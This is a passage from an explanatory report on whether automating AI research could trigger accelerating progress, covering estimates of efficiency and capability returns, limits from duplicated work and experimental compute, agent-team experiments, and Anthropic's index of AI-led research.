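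If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, the tasks people still do take up a growing share of the effort and slow research overall, which economists call the Baumol effect. If only capability improves fast enough, the laboratory has a nearly fixed AI workforce that can do almost anything, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers.

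In this model, then, neither more copies nor more capable ones can sustain an acceleration without the other.

### What the data say about each condition

Like r, each return is a ratio of two growth rates on a steady growth path, so Tadepalli can estimate it without knowing λ, β, η or μ separately. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the annual growth in work per unit of compute (0.92 log points) by the growth of staff at leading laboratories (0.86), which gives 1.07. Doubling cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, only slightly more than the twofold gain needed to double that effort again.

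The capability return takes more steps to estimate, because nobody outside the laboratories has a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the share of tasks AI can do from how long tasks take.

1. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. The longest horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 log points a year.
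2. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The human-only share is then the share of working hours that goes to tasks longer than the horizon.
3. That share falls as a power of task length, with an exponent of 1.31 estimated from 96 METR tasks that people have completed under timed conditions. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work.
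4. Only 46% of the growth in horizons counts, because larger training runs explain the rest and the condition holds computing fixed.

Software alone therefore shrinks the human-only share by 1.16 log points a year, or 69%. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation. The limit on research therefore rises by 1.16/(1 − 0.61), or about 3 log points. Dividing this by staff growth gives a capability return of 3.45.

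Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

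Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, and this result is more robust than the one on whether efficiency passes the threshold. Both returns are divided by staff growth, so an error in staff growth can't change which return is lower, but it can easily move efficiency across the threshold. If research input includes experimental compute and grows by 1.15 log points a year, the efficiency return drops to 0.80. The estimate of efficiency growth matters even more. The inference-price estimate that makes up half of Tadepalli's average would give a return of 1.36 by itself, and the slowest training estimate would give 0.10. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than all the other inputs together.

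The capability result is less secure than it looks because it rests on little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks take more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli fits the exponent to tasks longer than one hour, it falls from 1.31 to 0.52, which lowers the capability return to about 1.4. If σ is also zero, meaning that tasks can't substitute for one another, the return is about 0.5. The simulation's median is 2.01, well below the central estimate, because the ranges for these inputs extend further down than up.

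METR's tasks also differ from the problem the model is meant to solve, because they have a clearly defined scope and automatic scoring. Deciding what is worth studying has neither, and it may plausibly be what separates Radford from the students. A longer time horizon shows that AI can complete longer well-defined tasks, but it is weaker evidence that AI is taking over the choice of what to work on.

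Under Tadepalli's definitions, once AI can do a task at all, doing it better counts as efficiency. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would therefore appear in the model as a larger workforce for choosing research directions. The example of the students then applies within a single task, because the model implies that enough mediocre choices would equal one inspired choice. Tadepalli acknowledges this and argues that it is easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. That seems right for writing test code but doubtful for choosing a research programme.

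In the model, AI is also equally efficient at every task it can do. The newest abilities usually belong to the AI models that cost the most to run, so the AI workforce for recently automated tasks is probably smaller than the calibration implies. That would make efficiency even more likely to be the tighter limit. The model also leaves out experimental compute, and some work always remains human-only. If AI could do everything, the capability condition would disappear and efficiency would be the only limit.

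Real laboratories increase their computing over time. In the earlier central case, the number of copies grows 8.3-fold a year. If we count all the growth in time horizons, including the part due to larger training runs, the limit set by human-only tasks rises more than 600-fold a year under Tadepalli's central figures. Copies, rather than abilities, would then soon be scarce, which favours the labour-expansion account. With the lowest values for the exponent and σ, the limit rises only 2.7-fold a year and abilities stay scarce. Even the central figures don't show whether copies or abilities are scarcer today. If AI can currently do half of the tasks, many more copies would add little until AI can do more.

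### How many copies a better model is worth

Cunningham and colleagues allow number and quality to substitute for each other everywhere, but at a rate they try to estimate:

effective AI labour = K × C^γ

K is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and C is again the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One more point on the index therefore multiplies effective labour by e^γ. γ is estimated at about 0.15 to 0.3, so one point adds as much effective labour as running 16% to 35% more copies.

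The estimate of γ combines two findings. Ten times as much training compute raises a model's score by about 15 points, and Villalobos and Atkinson judged that 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could replace that increase in training compute. Dividing the natural logarithm of 10 by 15 points gives a γ of 0.15, and using 100 instead gives 0.31.

Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. Its later estimate, which starts in September 2024, is 14. At 15 points a year, better models are worth as much as multiplying the number of copies by between 9.5 and 90 each year. The number of copies at fixed ability grows 8.3-fold a year, so by this conversion better models contribute at least as much as more copies, and possibly ten times as much.

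Other measures of growth in copies also vary. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as many. That jump mostly reflects researchers adopting a new tool, so it is a poor guide to annual growth.

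A large contribution from model quality does not by itself support the recursive-speedup account. Scores rise partly because laboratories spend more on training and partly because algorithms improve, and people still did much of the work on those algorithms. The comparison concerns the value of better models, regardless of who or what improved them.

It also relies on an old exchange rate, based on estimates that Villalobos and Atkinson published in July 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Their evidence included agents that play the board game Hex and image-recognition networks with some of their connections removed. Cunningham and colleagues describe the resulting γ as out of date and note that it combines studies of different tasks and model generations.

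*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a more recent paper from the AI safety research organisation MIRI, compares two models, one trained with a tenth as much compute as the other. To score 70% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, the smaller model needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many as the larger model's 111,300. MIRI considers this consistent with the 2023 estimate. But the smaller model also uses less compute per token. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that the compute needed for one inference rises with the square root of training compute, so the smaller model would use about a third as much per token. It would then need less than five times as much compute in total, which puts γ near 0.10.

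The direction of the exchange also matters. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate of how much extra training saves on inference implies that ten times as much training is worth only about 3 to 10 times as many copies, which puts γ at 0.08 to 0.15. The lower end of Cunningham and colleagues' range therefore looks safer than the upper end, and 15 points may be worth no more copies than a laboratory gains in a year anyway.

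Over longer periods, the formula runs into the same problem as the students. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scores about 137 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra, released two years later, scores 166. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, the formula implies that between 80 and 6,700 copies of o1-mini could replace one copy of Astra. That is plausible for problems whose answers can be checked quickly and automatically, but hard to believe for problems o1-mini never solves. Villalobos and Atkinson expected even combinations of techniques to save no more than two or three orders of magnitude of compute, so γ is best used only to compare models of similar ability.

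The 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration concerns all research effort, including people and experiments, while the 16% to 35% range for γ concerns AI labour alone, so the two are not directly comparable. Cunningham and colleagues convert γ into an effect on total research effort by multiplying it by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, assuming that laboratories divide their budgets efficiently. If that share is 10%, one point on the index raises total research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. Reaching the threshold would require spending about half the research budget on running AI researchers if γ is 0.3, and essentially all of it if γ is 0.15.

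### Counting one advance twice

Copies grow 8.3-fold a year, and better models are worth at least 9.5 times as many copies. Multiplying these figures to get about 79-fold growth in AI research labour would count some of the same software progress twice.

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 copies of a model and its researchers discover how to get the same performance with a tenth of the computing. It could then run 10,000 copies of the same ability, or build a more capable model that needs as much computing as the old one did before the discovery and run 1,000 better copies. If each better copy is worth ten old ones, both options are equivalent to 10,000 old copies. The laboratory could also split the gain by running about 3,200 copies, each worth about 3.2 old ones, which again gives a total of about 10,000. Counting both gains in full would wrongly give 100,000.

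Laboratories choose between running more copies and training a better model whenever they decide how far to overtrain a small model. They face the same choice when they buy more chips. In an Epoch AI example, a company that uses 10^26 operations for training and 10^26 for inference buys another 10^26. It can double its output either by running twice as many copies or by training a better model. To quadruple its output, it would have to buy enough compute for both.

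Separate advances do add up. Cunningham and colleagues model training efficiency and inference efficiency as two technologies, each with its own stock of ideas. A better way to schedule requests on a chip makes copies cheaper to run without making the next model more capable, so a laboratory can combine its full benefit with that of a better training method. But published trends in prices and benchmark scores don't show how much of each comes from the same discoveries.

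A laboratory can avoid the error by first counting how many copies it could run of the model it actually uses, at that model's running cost, and then adjusting for quality. Suppose its computing grows 3.3-fold in a year, and its new model scores 15 points higher but costs three times as much to run per task. That threefold increase is the low end of what Gundlach and colleagues found for record-setting models. The laboratory can then run only 1.1 times as many copies, and with γ at 0.15, its effective AI labour grows about 10-fold, not 79-fold.

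If running costs rise 18-fold, the high end of their range, the same calculation gives only a 1.7-fold gain. The laboratory would then get more research labour, the full 8.3-fold gain, by filling its chips with cheaper copies at last year's level of ability. It would keep the new model for tasks the old one can't do.

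## What limits the gain from adding copies

A laboratory that gets 8.3 times as much research labour in a year will rarely make 8.3 times as much progress. If the duplication exponent λ is 0.5, it will make 2.9 times as much. But λ combines several unrelated problems into one number. Extra copies may repeat one another's work, run out of compute to test their ideas, or have to wait for people. Fixing one of these problems does little for the others.

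### Repeated work, fixed sequences and shared errors

Copies repeat one another's work when they outnumber the good ideas. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas and each copy picks one at random. Ten copies will try 9.6 different ideas on average, 100 copies will try 63, and 1,000 copies will try nearly all of them. Going from ten copies to 100 multiplies the ideas tried by 6.6, for a λ of 0.82. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies them by only 1.6, for a λ of 0.20. If the copies divided the list among themselves, λ would be 1 up to 100 copies and zero after that. Either way, anyone who measured λ with a few copies would overestimate the gain from many.

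Some work has to happen in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. Engineers have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, so no number of engineers could finish in ten minutes. Trammell argues that AI experiments also include computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but each one takes as long as before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that training runs can take three months or more.

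Copies of one model also share its blind spots. Suppose a laboratory asks its copies to vote on which idea to test, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Ten copies then judge as well as 3.6 independent voters, and 100 copies as well as 4.8. However many copies the laboratory adds, they never judge better than five independent voters. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects this problem to shrink, because developers could eventually train copies to differ from each other more than human colleagues do.

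### Why past estimates of λ may mislead

Published values of λ are closer to assumptions than measurements, because data from steady growth can be used to estimate only the ratio λ/β. Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 for the US economy assumes λ is 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 0.75, which fits the same history if β is about 2.3. Almeida and colleagues use a λ of 0.8.

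The choice of λ matters most when the workforce grows sharply. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's computing could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands. A thousandfold increase in the workforce would multiply the speed of progress by 32 if λ is 0.5, by 178 if it is 0.75, and by 1,000 if it is 1.

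Trammell objects to all such calculations. With any constant λ above zero, enough researchers can make technology advance as fast as anyone likes, which the robot factory shows to be implausible. He proposes that effective research input is the smaller of two quantities:

effective input = min(research labour, parallelisation ceiling)

People and machines can usefully divide, coordinate and recombine only so much research labour with the tools they have. Better tools raise that limit. A good factory simulator, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once.

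We can learn little from the historical record about where this ceiling lies, because research grew slowly enough for methods of coordination to keep up. US research effort grew roughly 36-fold in the 85 years from 1930 to 2015, or about 4.3% a year. At 8.3-fold a year, AI copies would grow by the same factor in 20 months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests, crediting Trammell, that a fast-growing AI workforce might do the easily divided tasks first, so that λ falls as the workforce grows.

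Whether the ceiling could stop an explosion depends on how fast better technology raises it. Suppose the chips are fixed, the number of copies grows in proportion to technology A, and the ceiling grows in proportion to A^τ. If τ is below 1, copies eventually outgrow the ceiling, and after that growth speeds up only if λτ is greater than β. Tadepalli's capability condition has the same form, with human-only tasks as the ceiling. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, each doubling of technology takes 19% less time than the last if the ceiling never binds. Once the ceiling binds, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last if τ is 0.75. If τ is 0.5, doubling times stay constant, so growth stops accelerating, though automation may already have raised the growth rate.

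Trammell thinks automating research would probably still produce an explosion, but that forecasts of its timing leave out a parameter hardly anyone has studied. AI researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge as the old ones and read each other's logs without any training, so the ceiling might jump when AIs replace human researchers. But that would help only until the copies reached the new ceiling. If their number grew 8.3-fold a year, this would take about two years even if the ceiling rose a hundredfold.

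### What happens when experimenters add agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They ran up to 100 agents, all using the small model Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including speeding up GPU code, writing formal proofs and attacking a web browser. An automatic scorer graded every attempt, and only the best one counted.

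Independent agents soon stopped adding much. On every task, 20 agents achieved at least 60% of the improvement that about 100 agents brought, and 50 agents achieved at least 81%. Statistics explains most of this. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of n attempts is

mean + a_n × standard deviation

where a_n is 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before.

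Adding agents to a team can lower its score, even when they share notes on a forum. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. They attribute this to agents copying each other until the whole team converges on one solution. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best answer within ten minutes.

Ten separate teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and by 27% on average across all 12. They also beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks where the two were compared, by 8% to 30%. On a task of formalising a mathematical proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best independent agent scored 19.0. Teams in which one agent assigned all the work did worse than independent agents on the three tasks reported, because the workers had to wait for the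 manager.

In the same experiment, teams of the small model beat five agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, on four of eight tasks at equal cost. The stronger model's scores varied little from run to run, so repeated runs added little.

The evidence on the largest teams is limited because each size above ten had only one to five runs. In the teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index showed only new and unread posts, so poor tools may explain part of the decline. This would fit Trammell's view that the ceiling depends on technology, and would mean that better forums could raise the ceiling.

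Other experiments on teams of agents give mixed results:

- *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares four parallel agents with one on four tasks. The four agents did better on three of them, by 21% on one, but gained nothing on a task of improving the training of a small language model. Letting agents communicate did not stop progress from flattening either. When a communicating team continued for 30 more proposals per agent, it gained only 1.4%.
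- *AIRA_2* (2026) fits the performance of AI research agents to a formula that rises with the logarithm of their number and the logarithm of their working time. The formula has diminishing returns built in, so a good fit is only weak evidence for them.
- In *ResearchGym* (2026), a single agent that could run several experiments at once did no better and sometimes did worse. It spent its time working out why the parallel jobs had failed instead of testing more ideas.

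None of these experiments yields a value for λ, because they measure scores on fixed tasks rather than rates of progress. They also put every agent on the same problem, whereas a laboratory with 100 worthwhile problems could give each one its own agent and avoid most of the repetition. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues' experiment had a scorer that could find the best of 100 answers without extra work, and research often has no such scorer. The results are therefore stronger evidence for small teams over large ones than for any particular limit on a laboratory's workforce.

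### Chips that run researchers cannot run experiments

Adding agents seems to help most when each has its own equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), N agents tested ideas on N physical robots, and adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a successful way to control the robots. *AutoScientists* (2026) compares crews of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents that run machine-learning experiments. Larger crews finished faster with results of similar quality per experiment, but the speed-up was less than proportional to crew size. It recommends using only as many agents as are needed to keep the available experimental compute in use.

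A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips must take compute away from experiments to run more copies. Suppose research effort is proportional to the square root of the product of copies and experiments. Raising the share of chips used for copies from 10% to 50% gives five times as many copies and 44% fewer experiments, so effort rises by 67%. Raising it from 50% to 90% gives 1.8 times as many copies but 80% fewer experiments, so effort falls by 40%.

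More efficient copies ease this trade-off between running copies and running experiments, since fewer chips can do the same thinking. But if half the chips run copies, cutting that share to almost zero can at most double the number of experiments. Beyond that, progress depends on how well more thinking can replace experiments, which the elasticity of substitution σ measures.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate this σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It assumes that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and research compute. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, such a company uses more compute per researcher, and a larger increase implies a higher σ. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a σ of 2.58 implies six times as much compute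 per researcher, while a σ of 0.5 implies 1.4 times as much.

Over the period, computing got much cheaper relative to wages, and computing per employee rose by even more. Whitfill and Wu's baseline regression therefore gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which implies that computing and researchers are close substitutes.

Their alternative regression counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing. Because those models kept growing, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if they could not replace experiments with researchers. This gives a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. (A negative σ is impossible in the model.)

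The table shows how much the gain from adding copies depends on which regression is right. In an online discussion, Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. The table's figures start from that split and assume that the number of researchers multiplies while experimental compute stays fixed. They leave out crowding.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times |
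|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.8 times | 240 times |
| 1 | 2.6 times | 17 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

The threshold for an explosion with fixed computing also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the return to research λ/β has to exceed 1, as in the simple labour explosion. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the research budget feeds back, so at OpenAI's labour share the return has to exceed 2.4. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, from Ho and Whitfill's work on three areas of AI research. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find, in which case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

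Neither regression deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to estimate many of the wages and guess which chips each company used. They did not observe research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute at every company, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024.

Assuming that research compute is always one third of training compute especially weakens the alternative regression, because it means the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes. For a given amount of training compute, the regression can then measure only whether headcount moved with relative prices. A σ near zero is therefore very weak evidence that companies can't replace experiments with thinking. The baseline avoids this problem but leaves out the growing size of the experiments a laboratory may need. Even a good estimate of σ might not stay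 accurate, since Whitfill accepts that σ could change over time. If it fell below 1 during an explosion, progress would speed up for a while and then fizzle.

### Small experiments and better choices

Laboratories could avoid a shortage of experimental compute if small experiments were informative enough. Running tests at a thousandth of full size would let a laboratory run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu model this and find that a fixed advantage of this kind speeds up progress but doesn't change whether it explodes. To change that, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

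Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether small experiments can predict results at larger scales. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further work might improve the methods. But small experiments may not reliably show what works in models many times larger. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible.

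More copies could help indirectly by working on extrapolation methods, but better judgement about which experiments to run would help more directly. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on this kind of judgement, estimates that AI's judgement doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each doubling also doubles what an experiment yields, one more point makes experiments 16% more productive. The overall gain is proportional to the share of research spending that goes to experiments AI directs. In the figures above, OpenAI's share for research compute is 59%. A laboratory with the same share that let AI direct every experiment would gain about 9% per point.

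Cunningham and colleagues left this channel out when they compared a 9% response with a 15% threshold, so the loop may be closer to sustaining itself than their calculation suggests. *TasteVal* also replaces an assumption of about 8 points per doubling in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, with its own estimate. This raises the share of simulations in which improving judgement alone produces a singularity from 51% to 88%. *TasteVal* calls these results "naive extrapolations", and it measures only some components of judgement.

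### Steps that people still do

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) examines how far progress can speed up while people still do some of the work. (He co-wrote the earlier task model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, and is not the Charles Jones of the idea production function.) In his model, machines do some research tasks and people do the rest, and a laboratory divides a fixed budget between them to make progress as fast as possible. The parameter θ measures how much weak tasks hold back strong ones. At θ = −1, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5 between tasks, progress depends on the harmonic mean of the output of all the tasks, so a few slow tasks can largely determine it.

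If machines become k times as productive at the tasks they already do, and θ is −1, progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / [1 − s(1 − 1/√k)]²

where s is the share of the research budget that goes to machines. Jones takes s as one third, roughly the share of US research spending that does not go to labour. Making the machines ten times as productive then speeds up progress 1.7 times, a hundredfold gain speeds it up 2.0 times, and infinitely productive machines speed it up only 2.25 times. If AI does just half of the machine tasks, with microscopes, buildings and the like making up the rest, the limit falls to 1.44.

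In this model, cheaper machines have the same effect as more productive ones, because only the ratio of price to productivity matters. A laboratory hits the same limit on how much progress can speed up whether it runs ten times as many copies for the same money or gets ten times as much from each. The limit rises only if machines take over more of the tasks people now do. If the machines were infinitely productive, progress could speed up at most fourfold if they took over a quarter of those tasks, 9-fold if they took over half, and 225-fold if they took over 90%.

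These limits are as tight as Jones suggests only if θ is near −1, and his evidence for that is suggestive but indirect. He cites his own work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found a median θ of about −1 across hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that work measured how different people's contributions combine, not how people combine with machines. Jones also points out that a computer does in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This shows that other steps can still limit the pace of research after some tools speed up one step, but not which steps would limit it if an AI could also write the code and propose the next regression.

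AI research may have fewer such steps than most fields. Jones himself expects AI to speed up progress enormously where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, and less where experiments matter more. AI research involves a good deal of both thinking and experiments. Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation could overcome the steps that remain. But Chan and colleagues say there is no data yet on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow research. They mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

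Checking results may be the hardest step to scale as copies are added. If a person needs an hour to check each result, 1,000 researchers each working 2,000 hours a year can check at most two million results a year, however many the copies produce. AI can take over much of the checking where tests are automatic, but this is harder where someone must judge whether a result means what the copies claim.

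### What software output shows about research

Software development is a rough example of what happens when AI speeds up one step of a process. In a study of 802 developers, reported by He and colleagues in July 2026, AI use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

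A bottleneck could explain why coding activity rose by up to 180% but releases rose by only 30%. If coding took 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. But the 180% is the top of a range, so it may not describe the same developers as the 30%. Companies may also have reasons to keep a fixed release schedule and put more changes into each release.

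These studies are good evidence that a large gain in one step need not reach the finished product. They are much weaker evidence of how fast research advances. A pull request can contain anything from a new training method to a spelling correction, and agents may simply split the same work into more requests. Downloads depend on what users want and how many new programs they have time to try, but neither limits a laboratory that uses its own discoveries. Software output also leaves out almost all experimental work. A researcher who writes code for three times as many experiments learns little more if the laboratory can run only as many as before.

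### What speed and judgement can overcome

Repeated work and the effort of coordinating colleagues limit the gain from adding copies, but not the gain from running the same copies faster. But faster copies do little to shorten a series of experiments. If each round of a project takes one day of thought and nine days of training runs, thinking ten times as fast shortens the round only from 10 days to 9.1. Better judgement can reduce the number of rounds. Shared errors limit the gain from both speed and numbers, since a faster copy still makes the same mistakes. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but all its copies share the ones that remain.

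A shortage of experimental compute limits the gain from faster researchers as much as the gain from more researchers, because both propose ideas faster than the laboratory can test them. Better judgement about which ideas to test helps only up to a point. In the earlier example, the laboratory can run 20 tests a month, so even perfect choices would find only 20 good ideas a month. Finding more would require more chips or tests that use less compute.

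Steps that only people can do limit the gain from adding copies, making them faster or improving them at tasks they already do. A better model gets around this limit only when it can take over one of those steps. Until then, hiring another person may be a better use of extra money.

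## Which observations would separate the two accounts

The labour-expansion and recursive-speedup accounts make different predictions about budgets, the effects of chip shortages, and which laboratories pull ahead. A laboratory's list of discoveries may not separate the accounts, because it could look much the same whether the laboratory doubled its progress by running more AI researchers or better ones.

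| Observation | Labour-expansion account | Recursive-speedup account | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers | Rises before progress speeds up | Can stay flat while progress speeds up | Cheaper computing adds copies without extra spending |
| Progress when computing stops growing | Slows as growth in copies slows | Keeps speeding up if the loop is strong enough | A chip shortage also cuts training and experiments, and efficiency gains still add copies |
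| Growth rate over many years | Rises, then holds steady | Keeps rising if the loop is strong enough | AI's growing share of the workforce can look like a lasting acceleration |
| Output per copy | Flat or falling | Rises with each new model | Problems get harder, and copies repeat one another's work |
| Laboratories with more chips against laboratories with better models | More chips win | Better models win | Chips also train better models, and rivals learn from each other |

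By a standard result in economics, if a laboratory divides its budget as well as possible, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. If 10% of the budget goes to AI researchers, doubling the number of copies adds only 7% to research effort, and doubling the effort would take about a thousand times as many copies. If the share is 50%, doubling the effort would take four times as many. If a laboratory doubled its progress while this share stayed near 10%, the gain would therefore be hard to explain by extra copies alone. Laboratories probably don't divide their budgets that well while they are still learning to use AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that the shares would still show what a company believes each input is worth.

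A halt in computing growth would be a more dramatic test. In the earlier central case, the number of copies grows 8.3-fold a year if the supply of chips keeps growing and 2.5-fold if it doesn't, so a halt would cut the growth rate of copies, measured in logs, by 56%. If copies are the main cause, technology growth should eventually fall by about the same proportion. Partial halts already happen. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But a company short of chips would probably cut several uses of computing at once, so an outsider couldn't tell which cut had slowed it down.

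Several years of rising growth in research labour would fit both accounts, so telling them apart by the growth rate would take longer. In the earlier example with 1,000 human researchers, the growth rate more than doubled every year until year 5, even though nothing in that model could keep growth accelerating.

Output per copy is easier to interpret if a laboratory also runs last year's model on this year's problems. Suppose a copy of the old model produced 10 useful results last year and produces 8 this year, while a copy of the new model produces 16. The problems have become 20% less rewarding, and the new model is twice as productive as the old one. Comparing only 10 with 16 would put the improvement at 60% instead of 100%.

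### A test that varies the model and the number of copies

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of research labour and experimental compute. They expect this to be expensive, and propose AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. Adding a second model to the experiment would address the two accounts directly. It could run like this:

1. The laboratory picks about a hundred open problems in AI training, each small enough to finish in a few weeks, with no solutions in either model's training data.
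2. It assigns each problem at random to an old model or a new one, and to ten copies or 40.
3. Every team gets the same calendar time, the same hours of human help and the same total experimental compute. (A fixed amount *per copy* would give the larger teams four times as many experiments.)
4. Reviewers who don't know which team did the work score the finished research, after retraining a larger model to check each claimed improvement. Failed and unfinished projects score zero.

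Scoring only finished research matters because a team can produce more code, proposals and experiments without discovering any more. The following average scores are invented:

| | 10 copies | 40 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8 | 16 |
| New model | 24 | 48 |

Quadrupling the copies doubles the score with either model, so the duplication exponent λ is 0.5 over this range. Switching from the old model to the new one triples the score with either number of copies. Tripling the score with the old model alone would take nine times as many copies, so one copy of the new model is worth nine of the old.

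A laboratory that went from ten old copies to 40 new ones would raise its score sixfold. In log points, the extra copies account for 39% of that gain and the better model for 61%. If a new copy costs four times as much to run as an old one, ten new copies are a better buy than 40 old ones, because they score 24 instead of 16 for the same money.

Real results would probably be less tidy. Suppose 40 copies of the new model scored only 30. Extra copies would then double the old model's score but raise the new model's by just 25%, and there would be no single correct way to divide the gain between the extra copies and the better model. Copies would account for 52% of the total gain if the laboratory added them first, and 17% if it upgraded the model first. Perhaps the new model's copies had used up the useful experiments. The laboratory could test this by giving some of the large teams twice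 the experimental compute. If their score rose to 45, experiments would be the likely bottleneck.

A hundred projects is a reasonable sample size. If scores vary from project to project by about one log point (a factor of 2.7), a hundred would be enough to measure the effect of quadrupling the copies to within a factor of about 1.5 either way. Testing whether extra copies help one model more than the other, with the same precision, would take four times as many projects.

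The experiment would show how much copies and quality are each worth, but the recursive-speedup account also claims that the models improve because of AI research. A second round could test that claim. The laboratory would train two successors from the same starting recipe with the same amount of computing, one using the old model's discoveries and the other using the new model's. It would then give both successors the same test.

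If the new model was three times as productive as the old one, and its successor is more than three times as productive as the old model's successor, the advantage has grown over one research cycle. That would be a sign that the loop might sustain itself. If the advantage has shrunk to 1.5-fold, AI research is helping but its effects are fading. One cycle couldn't show how much harder later improvements would be to find.

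### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

No laboratory has published such an experiment, so the evidence is less direct. Anthropic's automation index is the most detailed record of how much AI contributes to a laboratory's research. On this index, the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the Epoch AI scale that the index uses. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which counts as leading, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, but none had reached AL5.

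*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic based the ratings on about 15,000 research tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic grouped the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail, including the 378 narrow ones mentioned earlier. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Because Anthropic's product was grading its own contribution, outside raters could check a sample of a few hundred tasks for generous grading.

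Even with perfect grading, a modest improvement in the model could make the index jump. At least 64% of the work was at AL3 in August. If much of that work was already close to AL4, such an improvement would move a large share of it to AL4 at once.

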